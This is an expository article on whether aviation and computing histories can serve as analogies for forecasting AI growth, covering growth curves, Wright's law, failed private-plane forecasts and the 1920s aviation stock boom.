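# Early aviation and early computing as analogies for forecasting the growth of AI

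## What a historical analogy claims when it is used as a forecast

People who forecast the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from the histories of older technologies, especially aviation (from the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 to the jet airliner) and computing (from the room-sized machines of the 1940s to the personal computer and the cloud). Their arguments may concern how fast AI will improve, its price, how many people will use it, or which companies will end up controlling it. People made similar arguments about earlier technologies. In the 1920s they forecast the airplane's future from the automobile's, and in the 1960s they forecast the computer's from the electric power station's. Enough time has passed to check those forecasts against what happened.

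The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defined technology forecasting for the United States government's forecasters as, roughly, predicting when a machine, material or process will appear, how well it will perform or how fast it will spread. It listed analogy as one of several methods. Unlike trend extrapolation, which extends the new technology's own past data, a forecast by analogy uses data from another technology that is further along in its course. This makes analogy tempting when the new technology has little past data.

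### The parts of a forecast by analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out philosophers' standard form for arguments by analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. In a forecast, the source is the technology whose history is known, the target is the technology being forecast, and the further feature is something the target has not done yet, such as doubling every two years or levelling off.

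The mapping between source and target specifies which feature, quantity and date in one corresponds to which in the other. The source and target need not look alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes mapping as lining up things that play the same role in a system of relations. People then carry over whatever else belongs to that system in the source as candidate inferences, which they still have to check against the facts of the target.

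A forecast also needs a metric, the quantity whose growth it predicts. A comparison of AI with the personal computer (PC) shows how much a forecast depends on the mapping and the metric. The Harvard economist David Deming and his colleagues asked whether Americans were adopting generative AI faster than earlier technologies. To keep the metric the same, they copied the wording of the government's Current Population Survey, which had asked about PCs in 1984 and the internet in 2001, and substituted generative AI, Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024). About two years after the launch of ChatGPT, 39.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, compared with 20 percent for the internet after two years and for PCs after three, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. The lead was small at work, where the NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports 28 percent for AI after two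 years and 25 percent for PCs after three. Using data from late 2024, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* also found AI ahead of the PC at work.

All these figures depend on the choice of year zero. The researchers reasonably started each clock at the first mass-market product, which for the PC meant IBM's machine of 1981. But Apple had been selling the Apple II since 1977, and counting from then puts the 1984 survey in the PC's seventh year and increases AI's lead. Starting AI's clock in 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to its GPT-3 model, shrinks the lead instead. The comparison becomes a forecast only when someone adds the claim that AI use will follow the PC's later path.

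The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of dates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit METR, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The tasks come mostly from software and have answers that a program can check, so messier work may give a different curve. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared projections from METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own internal use of AI, and found that real-world task length grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. A forecaster who says that AI is growing "like" an earlier technology has to specify which of these curves they mean.

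The last part is an often unstated assumption that whatever drove the source also drives the target. The National Research Council warned that even a plain extrapolation can fail when the forces behind the old trend change. An analogy can also fail because those forces never operated in the target. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse made a version of this assumption a formal requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account, the feature carried over must have a causal link to the features that source and target share, and the essential causes must not have been shown to be missing from the target. Forecasters often reduce the causes to one key variable that is supposed to determine when a technology becomes possible or useful. For powered flight, a natural candidate is engine power per pound of weight.

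The same test applies to differences. Airplanes burn fuel and AI models run on electricity, but this difference affects the forecast, and so counts as a disanalogy, only if fuel had something to do with the growth in question.

Hesse's requirement is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and correctly guessed, with no causal theory to connect them, that metal points would attract lightning too. But he could test his guess in the next thunderstorm, whereas a thirty-year forecast of AI based on aviation takes thirty years to test. Until then, most of the evidence for the forecast is the causal explanation behind it.

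### Illustrations and commitments

Many analogies with aviation or computing contain no prediction that anyone could score. Analogical arguments range from near proof to weak suggestion. At the strong end, engineers work out the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. At the weak end, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might hold life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. He claimed little more than that the idea should be taken seriously.

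Historical analogies are usually closer to Reid. In 1965 the historian Bruce Mazlish edited a NASA-sponsored volume comparing the space program with the American railroads. According to Launius (2013), in *The Railroad and the Space Program Revisited*, its contributors wanted to learn from the record of government support for private investment in infrastructure. They could do that without predicting dates. The historian McCray (2012) writes in *One Giant Leap?* that analogies suggest possibilities but do not prove them.

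"AI today is where aviation was in 1903" is an illustration in this sense. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to specify which years correspond and how fast AI develops relative to aviation. Suppose 1903 corresponds to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and AI develops at the same pace as aviation. Then the first scheduled airline, of 1914, corresponds to 2033, and the first jet airliner service, of 1952, to 2071. If AI moves twice as fast, the jet airliner's counterpart arrives around 2046. The slogan is equally compatible with both dates, so even if it is accurate, it is not evidence for either. A forecast by analogy must include a date, a rate or a ceiling, and the forecaster needs to justify the pace as well as the starting point.

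Some evidence suggests that making analogies explicit improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list analogies, rate how similar each was to the target case, and match each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the target. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. Across eight conflict situations, 46 percent of these forecasts were right, compared with 32 percent for unaided experts, who did little better than chance. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 percent of forecasts were right. However, the experts were predicting decisions in conflicts, so the results may not apply to forecasting a growth curve over several decades.

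### Four things an analogy may forecast

An analogy may concern a technology's performance, its cost, its spread among users (diffusion), or the structure of its industry, meaning how many firms there are and who controls what. Specialists treat at least some of these separately. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of methods for extrapolating technical progress, excludes studies of diffusion as a separate subject.

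The forecast "AI will go the way of the airplane" could mean stagnation or a more than tenfold expansion, depending on the metric. Jet airliners today cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707 of 1958, yet the world's airlines carried roughly 300 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019. Fares, adjusted for inflation, fell well below their 1970s level. The number of companies building large airliners shrank, and after Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997, Boeing and Airbus had nearly the whole market. Progress in performance also depends on the measure, since airliners kept burning less fuel per passenger long after they stopped getting faster.

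### Exponential growth and Moore's law

Most of the forecasts assume one of two curves. Under exponential growth a quantity rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time:

y(t) = A · e^(bt)

Here A is the starting value, b is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, or roughly 0.69 / b, and it stays the same however large y becomes.

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most advanced chips had been doubling about every year since 1959, and he expected this to continue for at least another decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The law held for more than 50 years, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, and it helped bring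 about the boom in personal computing. Researchers also apply the name to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. A rival rule, Wright's law, ties the fall in cost to cumulative production instead.

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Doubling every two years means growth of 41 percent a year and a factor of 32 in a decade, while doubling every year gives a factor of 1,024 in a decade. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which multiplies them by 3.3 each year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets this rate beside Moore's law and concludes that AI systems become over three times more capable each year. The arithmetic is right, but it measures the length of tasks a model can handle, and whether tripling that length makes the model three times as capable depends on what "capable" means.

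### Logistic growth and the hidden ceiling

The other curve is the logistic or S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling L:

y(t) = L / (1 + a · e^(−bt))

The constant a sets how far below the ceiling the curve begins. Growth is steepest at the inflection point, where y is half of L. For diffusion, L has a known upper bound, because no more than 100 percent of households can own a computer. For performance, L is usually unknown, and the forecaster has to argue for it from physics or estimate it from the data.

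The ceiling of a logistic curve is nearly impossible to estimate from early data. The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every year with a logistic curve that has the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 11% |
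| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 97% |

In the last column, the percentage by which the logistic curve falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the curves differ by 1 percent. If measurements are accurate to within 10 percent, nobody can tell the curves apart until the technology reaches 10 percent of the ceiling, and by then the exponential is only a little over three doublings from the ceiling.

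AI researchers have run into this problem with METR's data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and put the inflection point at June 2025, already in the past. They also modeled capability as the product of two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. A product of staggered logistic curves can keep rising as long as a new curve starts to climb when the last one flattens, so an apparent exponential may be a series of separate breakthroughs. This second model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. They offered it as a plausible alternative, without ruling out continued exponential growth.

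Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried four curve shapes, one of them with a ceiling, and found that all four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential curve put the date when AI models could do tasks that take a human 125 years at mid-2032, and a faster-than-exponential curve put it at late 2029. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached tasks that take a human one month.

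Later evidence has gone against the early ceiling. A logistic curve with its inflection in June 2025 levels off at twice its value on that date. GPT-5, released that August, managed tasks of about three hours, so the ceiling should be about six hours or less. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, though Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026 METR reported on a review of internal data at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That figure uses a different metric, covers only well-defined tasks, and comes from a report in which Anthropic blacked out most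 of the evidence METR considered most useful. It is still hard to reconcile with a plateau in mid-2026. A higher ceiling remains possible, and the curve alone would give little warning of it.

### A short chronology of aviation

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1903 | Orville and Wilbur Wright make the first sustained, controlled flights in a powered airplane, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina; the longest lasts 59 seconds |
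| 1909 | Louis Blériot flies across the English Channel |
| 1914 | The first scheduled passenger airline to use airplanes opens, between St. Petersburg and Tampa, Florida |
| 1919 | John Alcock and Arthur Brown fly the Atlantic without stopping |
| 1927 | Charles Lindbergh flies alone from New York to Paris |
| 1936 | American Airlines puts the Douglas DC-3 into service |
| 1939 | The Heinkel He 178, the first turbojet airplane, flies in Germany |
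| 1947 | Chuck Yeager flies faster than sound in the Bell X-1 |
| 1952 | The British airline BOAC starts the first jet airliner service, with the de Havilland Comet |
| 1958 | Pan American starts flying the Boeing 707 across the Atlantic |
| 1970 | Pan American puts the Boeing 747 into service |
| 1976 | British Airways and Air France begin supersonic passenger service with Concorde |

### A short chronology of computing

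| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania unveil ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer built for the US Army |
| 1947 | John Bardeen and Walter Brattain make the first working transistor at Bell Labs |
| 1951 | Remington Rand delivers a UNIVAC I to the US Census Bureau |
| 1958–59 | Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce separately devise the integrated circuit |
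| 1961 | Researchers at MIT demonstrate time-sharing, in which many users work at once on one central computer through terminals |
| 1964 | IBM announces the System/360, a family of compatible mainframes (large central computers) |
| 1965 | Gordon Moore publishes his observation about components per chip |
| 1971 | Intel puts the 4004 microprocessor on sale |
| 1975 | MITS sells the Altair 8800, a computer in kit form for hobbyists |
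| 1977 | Apple launches the Apple II |
| 1981 | IBM launches its Personal Computer |
| 1991 | Tim Berners-Lee opens the World Wide Web to the public |
| 2006 | Amazon starts renting out storage and computing power over the internet, an early form of cloud computing |

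## The airplane as the next automobile, 1920s to 1940s

In the first half of the twentieth century, many Americans expected private airplanes to spread as cars had. The car had gone from a luxury for the rich to an ordinary family possession in about 25 years, and forecasters used it as a guide to how many small private planes people would own or buy. Several of them gave numbers and dates, so the comparison is easy to check against what happened.

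The historian Joseph Corn explains the appeal of a personal airplane in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel*. People who had seen horse-drawn vehicles give way to electric streetcars, then bicycles, then the Ford Model T in one lifetime thought a "flivver" (a small, cheap car) of the air had to come next. A few rich men already used aircraft like cars. In 1913, according to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*, Harold McCormick, whose father had founded International Harvester, commuted 25 miles to Chicago by flying boat. The flying boat cost $7,000 when a car cost $500, but early cars had also been expensive until Henry Ford brought the price down.

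Ford tried to do the same for airplanes with a "Model T of the air". The Truth About Cars' *Henry Ford's Flying Flivver* (2014) reports that the two experienced men in his aircraft division read his brief and wanted nothing to do with it. The prototype he showed in 1926 had a single seat, so it could hardly replace a family car. In 1928 Ford's friend Harry Brooks died when he crashed one of the planes at Miami. Ford suspended production, and two years later he stopped making aircraft altogether.

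### A million planes by 1945

In 1930 Charles Coolidge Parlin, a market researcher at the Curtis Publishing Company, predicted that Americans would own 250,000 private planes within ten years and a million within fifteen. The Auckland Sun's *One Million Planes* (1930) gives his calculation. He expected 2.75 million Americans to have incomes above £1,000 a year (about $5,000) by 1945. He subtracted 40 percent for age, health and other reasons, which left 1.65 million possible buyers. If half of them bought a plane, they would own 825,000, and businesses, airlines and flying clubs would bring the total to about a million.

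The result depends on the assumption that half would buy, and the calculation includes no reason for this. The newspaper's reason was the growth in the number of cars, which rose 200-fold, from 8,000 in 1900 to 1,625,000 fifteen years later. If that was any guide, the newspaper said, the plane market had "a rosy time ahead".

TIME reported that sixteen years earlier Parlin had studied the car industry and correctly forecast its mergers, its used-car crises and the failure of many manufacturers. Recent production figures also supported his forecast for aircraft. The Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1955* (1955) shows that American factories built 342 civil aircraft in 1925 and 5,516 in 1929, an average doubling every year. But fast early growth says little about how high the total will go, and production fell to 803 in 1932. During the Second World War the country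 had about 25,000 civil aircraft, according to *Post-War Flying Previewed*, one fortieth of what Parlin had predicted for 1945.

The Depression and the war explain only part of this miss, because after 1945 Americans had money to spend and aircraft factories had spare capacity, yet the fleet remained far below a million aircraft.

### The $700 airplane

Eugene Vidal, who took charge of civil aviation at the Department of Commerce in 1933, thought price was the obstacle to mass ownership of airplanes. TIME's *$700 Plane?* reported that workers built airplanes practically by hand, so even a modest one cost about $2,000. Vidal believed that a run of 10,000 would let a manufacturer stamp out standard parts, as carmakers did, and sell a two-seater for $700, about as much as a medium-priced car. He sent a questionnaire to some 34,000 pilots, student pilots and mechanics, and most replies were favorable.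 But everyone he asked was already involved in aviation, and the plane did not exist.

The Public Works Administration allotted $500,000 to the project, TIME reported, but the scheme collapsed after the agency's lawyers objected that private planes were not public works. Manufacturers also had doubts. The alloy alone for Vidal's all-metal plane would have cost $360, according to American Heritage. Vidal instead used his bureau's power to buy aircraft for its own pilots, and ordered five experimental "safety planes" from five builders. The bureau also funded work on converting car engines for aircraft, which led to two Ford-powered planes that reached production, the Arrow Sport and the Funk Model B, according to General Aviation News (2015). Planes with car engines still cost more than cars. When another company announced a plane with a Plymouth engine, along the lines Vidal had proposed,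 TIME gave its expected price as $2,000.

### Wright's law

In the same years the engineer Theodore P. Wright worked out how the cost of an airplane falls as a factory builds more of them. Wright was director of engineering at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright. His 1936 paper apparently owed something to the mass production of cars and to the dream of family airplanes, writes Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a history and test of the idea. Wright plotted the cost of each airplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the result looked like a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

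C(n) = C(1) · n^(−k)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and k sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−k). On an "80 percent curve", the rate most often associated with Wright's paper, each doubling leaves 80 percent of the previous cost, so k is about 0.32. If the first plane costs $10,000, the later ones cost:

| Plane number | Doublings | Cost | Share of first cost |
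|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | $8,000 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | $6,400 | 64% |
| 32 | 5 | $3,277 | 33% |
| 128 | 7 | $2,097 | 21% |
| 512 | 9 | $1,342 | 13% |
| 1,024 | 10 | $1,074 | 11% |

After ten doublings, a plane costs about 11 percent as much as the first. But each doubling requires more planes and saves less per plane. The second plane is $2,000 cheaper than the first, while the last doubling in the table takes 512 more planes and lowers the cost of a plane by $268.

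Wright gave practical reasons for the decline. Workers get better with practice, design changes interrupt them less often, machine setup time is spread over more units, and better tooling lets less skilled people do the work. His data were limited, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one series and fewer than 40 in another. Wartime production provided a much larger test. At Boeing's main plant in Seattle, the first five production B-17 bombers took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor. By August 1944, a B-17 took 15,316. A simple fit to these data gives 27.9 percent fewer hours per doubling, a steeper decline than Wright's curve.

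Mishina warns against taking this number at face value. The fit fails a standard statistical check, and in most such data, experience and the rate of output grow together, so it is hard to tell whether practice or scale reduced the hours. The price the government paid also fell much less than the hours, from $242,200 to $144,824, because materials made up most of the cost and Boeing kept improving the plane. Still, the basic relationship has held up well in other industries, and researchers have used it to forecast the costs of many technologies.

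Vidal's figure of 10,000 planes looks reasonable under the law. A fall from $2,000 to $700 on an 80 percent curve takes 4.7 doublings, or a 26-fold increase in cumulative production. A company that charged $2,000 for its 400th plane, and whose prices followed its costs, would reach $700 at about its 10,400th plane. The $360 of metal would have made this harder, because building more planes does little to lower the price of alloy.

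But the law only gives the cost of the 10,000th plane if someone builds it. It doesn't show how many planes people will buy at each price, so forecasters assumed that demand for planes would resemble demand for cars. This made their reasoning circular: planes would be cheap because millions of people would buy them, and millions would buy them because they were cheap. The same reasoning had proved right for the Model T because millions of people wanted a car at a price that Ford could reach.

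### The boom and collapse of 1946 and 1947

Expectations rose again during the war. William Burden, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Air, predicted in the Ashburton Guardian's *Future of Aviation* (1943) that 500,000 planes would be operating in the United States within a decade. In *Post-War Flying Previewed*, he predicted 400,000 civil aircraft within ten years of the war's end. TIME reported that the government's Office of War Information thought the country might have half a million planes before 1950, counting military ones. The highest forecast came in 1945, when a Saturday Evening Post study predicted between 3 and 15 million personal planes. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) expected between 400,000 and 2 million within ten years of the war's end.

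For a year, sales seemed to bear the optimists out. These are the Aircraft Industries Association's figures for civil aircraft of all types built in the United States:

| Year | Civil aircraft built |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 6,844 |
| 1945 | 2,047 |
| 1946 | 35,001 |
| 1947 | 15,617 |
| 1948 | 7,302 |
| 1949 | 3,545 |
| 1951 | 2,477 |
| 1954 | 3,389 |

Of the planes built in 1946, 33,254 were personal planes, and Macy's in New York was selling them on the same floor as clothing. Production then fell by more than half in each of the next three years. Manufacturers did not build 10,000 planes in a year again until 1965, according to Plane & Pilot's *Plane Facts*.

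General Aviation News (2013) blames the collapse on veterans' money troubles, layoffs in the war industries, the cost of college, and young families' lack of interest in owning a plane. The last reason probably matters most, because household appliances kept selling strongly, as American Heritage points out.

The forecasts of the total fleet were no more accurate. There were 81,000 civil aircraft in operation at the end of 1946, and factories built about 43,500 more over the next eight years. Even if nobody had scrapped or exported any, the fleet would have been only about 125,000 at the end of 1954. That is less than a third of the CAA's lowest forecast and about 4 percent of the Post's.

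Wright, who was head of the CAA by 1947, shared the optimism. Aviation Week (1947) reported that he stood by the agency's forecast that personal plane sales would rise fivefold by 1955, from 30,000 in 1946 to about 150,000 a year. But he said this would require a better and cheaper plane, ideally a four-seater for about $4,900. Manufacturers saw no prospect of lower production costs. They built 7,205 civil aircraft in 1956 and fewer than half as many in 1954, according to the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1958* (1958).

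Under Wright's own law, how far costs fell depended on how many planes people bought. By the end of 1947 American factories had built about 97,000 civil aircraft. If output had then climbed steadily to 150,000 a year in 1955, the cumulative total would have grown sevenfold by the end of 1954, and an 80 percent curve would have cut costs by almost half. In fact factories built fewer than 28,000 more planes in those seven years, enough for a cut of about 8 percent. This calculation is crude because it lumps together very different aircraft, but it suggests that Wright could have been right about how costs fall with output and still never have seen his $4,900 plane, because people had to buy many more planes before costs could fall that far.

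### Ogburn and the birth rate

Some forecasters used the expected spread of private planes to predict changes in society. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn and two colleagues published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which described aviation's likely effects on 21 areas of life, including religion, crime and marketing. The book was cautious for its time. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*, Dominick Pisano, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, calls Ogburn a voice of reason and restraint and credits him with a number of insightful predictions.

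Ogburn's best-remembered prediction is that aviation would probably reduce the number of births slightly. He reasoned that families had put off having a child to afford a car, so some would have fewer children to afford an aircraft. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell's account of this prediction.

His premise about ownership was wrong. The 81,000 civil aircraft of 1946 amounted to about one for every 470 American households, even counting those that belonged to companies. His claim that owners would have smaller families is hard to check, but it could not have mattered much at that scale. Even if each plane had meant one fewer birth, the total would have been 81,000 over many years, and Americans had about 3.8 million babies in 1947 alone. The number of births rose, and stayed above 4 million a year from 1954 to 1964. It later fell for reasons unrelated to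 family airplanes.

Even the lesson that Ogburn drew from cars looks doubtful now, because the number of cars in the United States roughly doubled between 1945 and 1955, in the middle of the baby boom. He applied a weak causal claim about cars to airplanes, which never became common enough to have the effect he predicted, and saying "slightly" did not fix either mistake.

### The differences between planes and cars

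The differences between planes and cars that made these forecasts wrong were visible at the time. In August 1945 the War Department issued the American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?*, a pamphlet for soldiers' discussion groups. It pointed out that a plane could take you from St. Louis to Buffalo but not the children to school, your wife to the grocery store or you to your job. It argued that planes would not displace cars until they could do everything cars did and also fly.

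Suppose that a car averages 50 miles an hour and a light plane 100, and that getting to and from the airfields and preparing the plane takes an hour. The plane saves an hour of travel for every 100 miles, so it breaks even on a trip of 100 miles. Almost all the journeys that made the car a necessity are shorter than that. Doubling the plane's speed to 200 miles an hour would only reduce the break-even distance to about 67 miles.

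Private planes also lacked good places to land. The country had 16,752 communities but only about 3,000 airports that private planes could use, many of them badly placed or crowded. *Post-War Flying Previewed* answered that motorists had needed good roads too, and those were built. But pilots would still need a car to get from even a perfect airfield to the front door, which motorists could reach even on bad roads. Vidal's bureau had tried to get around this with an autogiro, a forerunner of the helicopter, that could also drive on the road. It cruised there at 25 miles an hour, half the speed of a Ford sedan, and the extra weight such hybrids needed for driving made them fly worse.

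Flying also took more skill than driving, and mistakes were more dangerous. A pilot's license required at least 10 hours of instruction and 30 hours of solo flying, the American Historical Association noted, and officials blamed pilot error for more than half of the 17,050 air accidents between 1928 and 1937. The engineer Fred Weick tried to remove this difference. His daughter later said he wanted to build "the Model T of the sky", according to Smithsonian Magazine. His two-seat Ercoupe resisted stalls and spins, and it had no rudder pedals, so the pilot steered with a wheel, as in a car. Beginners loved it, but if a gust lifted one wing during a landing, the pilot could not level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal near the ground. Weick admitted that simpler controls had not made flying foolproof.

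Weather made the plane unreliable as well as dangerous. Private pilots of the time learned "contact flying", which meant navigating by looking at the ground. In fog they could lose sight of it, and they could not slow to a crawl or pull over as a driver can. The pamphlet described a private plane that could land in dense fog as a Sunday-supplement fantasy. Anyone who commuted by air would therefore have had to keep a car for mornings with bad weather.

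Vidal and Wright worked to narrow the price difference between planes and cars. The American Historical Association estimated that a $2,000 plane cost about $1,000 a year to run for 100 hours of flying, so seven years of ownership came to $9,000, enough to buy and run three or four good cars in succession. Yet a low price might not have been enough. A survey of a hundred plane owners in one part of the country found an average income of $2,200, less than half of Parlin's cutoff, so some people of modest means bought planes when they wanted them badly enough. Many prewar buyers had sold their planes because, besides the upkeep, getting to the airport took too long and flying was less useful than they expected. The average owner kept a plane for three and a half years, about half its useful life.

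The pamphlet also offered a better comparison than the Model T. Before the war, Americans had bought about 50,000 Cadillacs a year at roughly $2,000 each. A forecast of 50,000 planes a year would still have been too high, at 1.5 times actual sales in 1946 and about 14 times in 1949, but Wright's figure of 150,000 a year was more than 20 times what manufacturers built in 1956. The pamphlet quoted predictions for the private fleet as low as 20,000 planes, so more cautious forecasts were available. The optimists knew about most of the obstacles and expected engineers and town councils to remove them.

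Other analogies have misled forecasters in a similar way. In *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, Schnaars (2009) examined two of the twentieth century's longest-running forecasts by analogy and concluded that both analogies did more to misdirect than to gauge demand accurately. Two prominent cases don't show how often analogy fails in general. In an earlier book, Schnaars found that only about 20 percent of technology forecasts of all kinds were accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. He advised asking who the customers are, whether the new product benefits them more than what they already have, and whether the benefit is worth the cost.

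The private plane passes this test for a few customers. In Alaska, Nevada, Montana and Wyoming, where distances are long and people are few, many residents have used planes to get to work, shop and visit friends. American Heritage also describes Casa de Aero, a settlement of 32 families about 40 miles from Chicago, where people kept planes in attached garages and taxied to a private airstrip. Most of the breadwinners were airline pilots who flew to their jobs at O'Hare Airport.

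## The aviation boom of the 1920s and the AI boom

Family airplanes never caught on, but American airlines grew quickly in the same years. Many people who bought aviation shares made a great deal of money and then lost it. Writers on AI draw two forecasts from the period: that investors in AI will lose heavily, and that AI will keep spreading anyway, as air travel did.

### Passengers, planes and shares

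The figures below come from *The Aircraft Year Book for 1936* (1936), published by the industry's trade association, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America. The last column gives the money Congress set aside for air mail in the fiscal year that began that July.

| Year | Airline passengers | Airline miles flown (millions) | Commercial aircraft built | Air mail funds ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
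| 1925 | – | – | 268 | 0.5 |
| 1926 | 5,782 | 4.6 | 604 | 2.0 |
| 1927 | 12,594 | 5.2 | 1,565 | 4.7 |
| 1928 | 52,934 | 10.5 | 3,542 | 14.5 |
| 1929 | 165,263 | 20.2 | 5,357 | 19.3 |
| 1930 | 385,910 | 28.8 | 1,937 | 24.6 |
| 1931 | 457,753 | 43.4 | 1,582 | 27.0 |
| 1932 | 504,575 | 48.3 | 549 | 26.5 |
| 1933 | 546,235 | 50.8 | 591 | 22.0 |
| 1934 | 537,637 | 42.6 | 772 | 19.0 |
| 1935 | 908,185 | 59.5 | 1,109 | 18.7 |

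Passenger numbers rose almost 29-fold between 1926 and 1929, and another 5.5-fold by 1935, in the middle of the Depression. Barger (1951), in *Airlines*, combined passengers, mail and express into one index and found that the output of domestic airlines grew from 1926 to 1946 without a setback. Aircraft factories did much worse, building 90 percent fewer commercial planes in 1932 than in 1929. In 1935 their output was still about a fifth of the peak.

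The airlines had only 619 planes in service in 1929, so most of the planes built that year went elsewhere, largely to private owners, flying schools and small operators. That market collapsed. The airlines also learned to do more with fewer planes. In 1935 they had 454, which carried an average of about 2,000 passengers each, up from 267 in 1929. Their orders went to a few builders of large aircraft. In 1935 multi-engine cabin monoplanes made up a tenth of the commercial planes built but 57 percent of their value. Sales at Douglas, which made such planes, rose from $2 million in 1932 to almost $21 million in 1937, according to *The Demand for Aircraft and the Aircraft Industry, 1907–1958* (1960).

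Aviation shares boomed after Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris in May 1927. Shares in the aircraft maker Curtiss rose from $17 in 1925 to $34 in the month of the flight and $125 in June 1928, according to the blog post *From Soaring Dreams to Crashing Reality*. Wright Aeronautical, which made Lindbergh's engine, sold for less than $20 a share in May 1927. People who bought then had made ten to twenty times their money by 1929, according to a 1929 article reprinted in Click Americana's *After Charles Lindbergh's historic flight, he bet big on the airplane business*. TIME reported that when a new company announced a combined train and plane service across the country, thousands of small speculators all wanted air stocks at once. General Aviation News puts the aviation securities of the 20 months after Lindbergh's flight at $1 billion. That was about 30 times the value, excluding engines,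 of all the commercial aircraft built in 1929.

In September 1929, TIME's *AERONAUTICS* (1929) reported that investors had put $750 million into aviation but very few manufacturers or airlines were making money. Wright Aeronautical had earned $900,000 in 1927 and $2.4 million in 1928, and its investors had hoped for $5 million in 1929. According to TIME, it earned $900,000 again, a fall the magazine compared to the air pocket that had "engulfed all aviation securities". Investors had expected too much of aviation in particular. The Depression can't account for most of the shortfall, because the stock market didn't crash until late October.

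*The 1931 Aircraft Year Book* (1931) called 1930 a disappointment for speculators who had counted on business staying at the level of 1928 and 1929, but the greatest year so far for air transport. The trade association that published it had reason to be optimistic, but the passenger figures support its claim about air transport.

### Mail contracts and federal rules

The first airlines were mainly mail carriers. In 1925 Congress passed the Kelly Act, which allowed the Post Office to pay private companies to fly the mail. The Post Office first granted twelve contracts, according to Salem Press' *Historical Encyclopedia of American Business*, and some of the winners grew into United and Eastern Air Lines. Juan Trippe, who founded Pan American, carried mail from Key West to Havana and added a few passengers to increase his profits.

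After Lindbergh's flight, people sent far more letters by air, and the Post Office cut the price from 10 cents to 5. Click Americana's article describes small mail contractors going from near bankruptcy to sudden prosperity. The airlines carried 434,000 pounds of mail in 1926 and 7.8 million in 1929, though part of the increase came from routes the government had previously flown itself. The government was the airlines' most important customer, and Congress kept raising the air mail budget after the 1929 stock market crash, to a peak of $27 million in the fiscal year 1931–32, during the worst of the Depression.

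Federal regulation also helped. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots and aircraft and marking air routes. The department's aviation budget rose from $550,000 in 1926–27 to $10.4 million in 1931–32. Almost $9 million of the 1931–32 budget paid for navigation facilities such as beacons, which let airlines fly at night along routes lit with public money.

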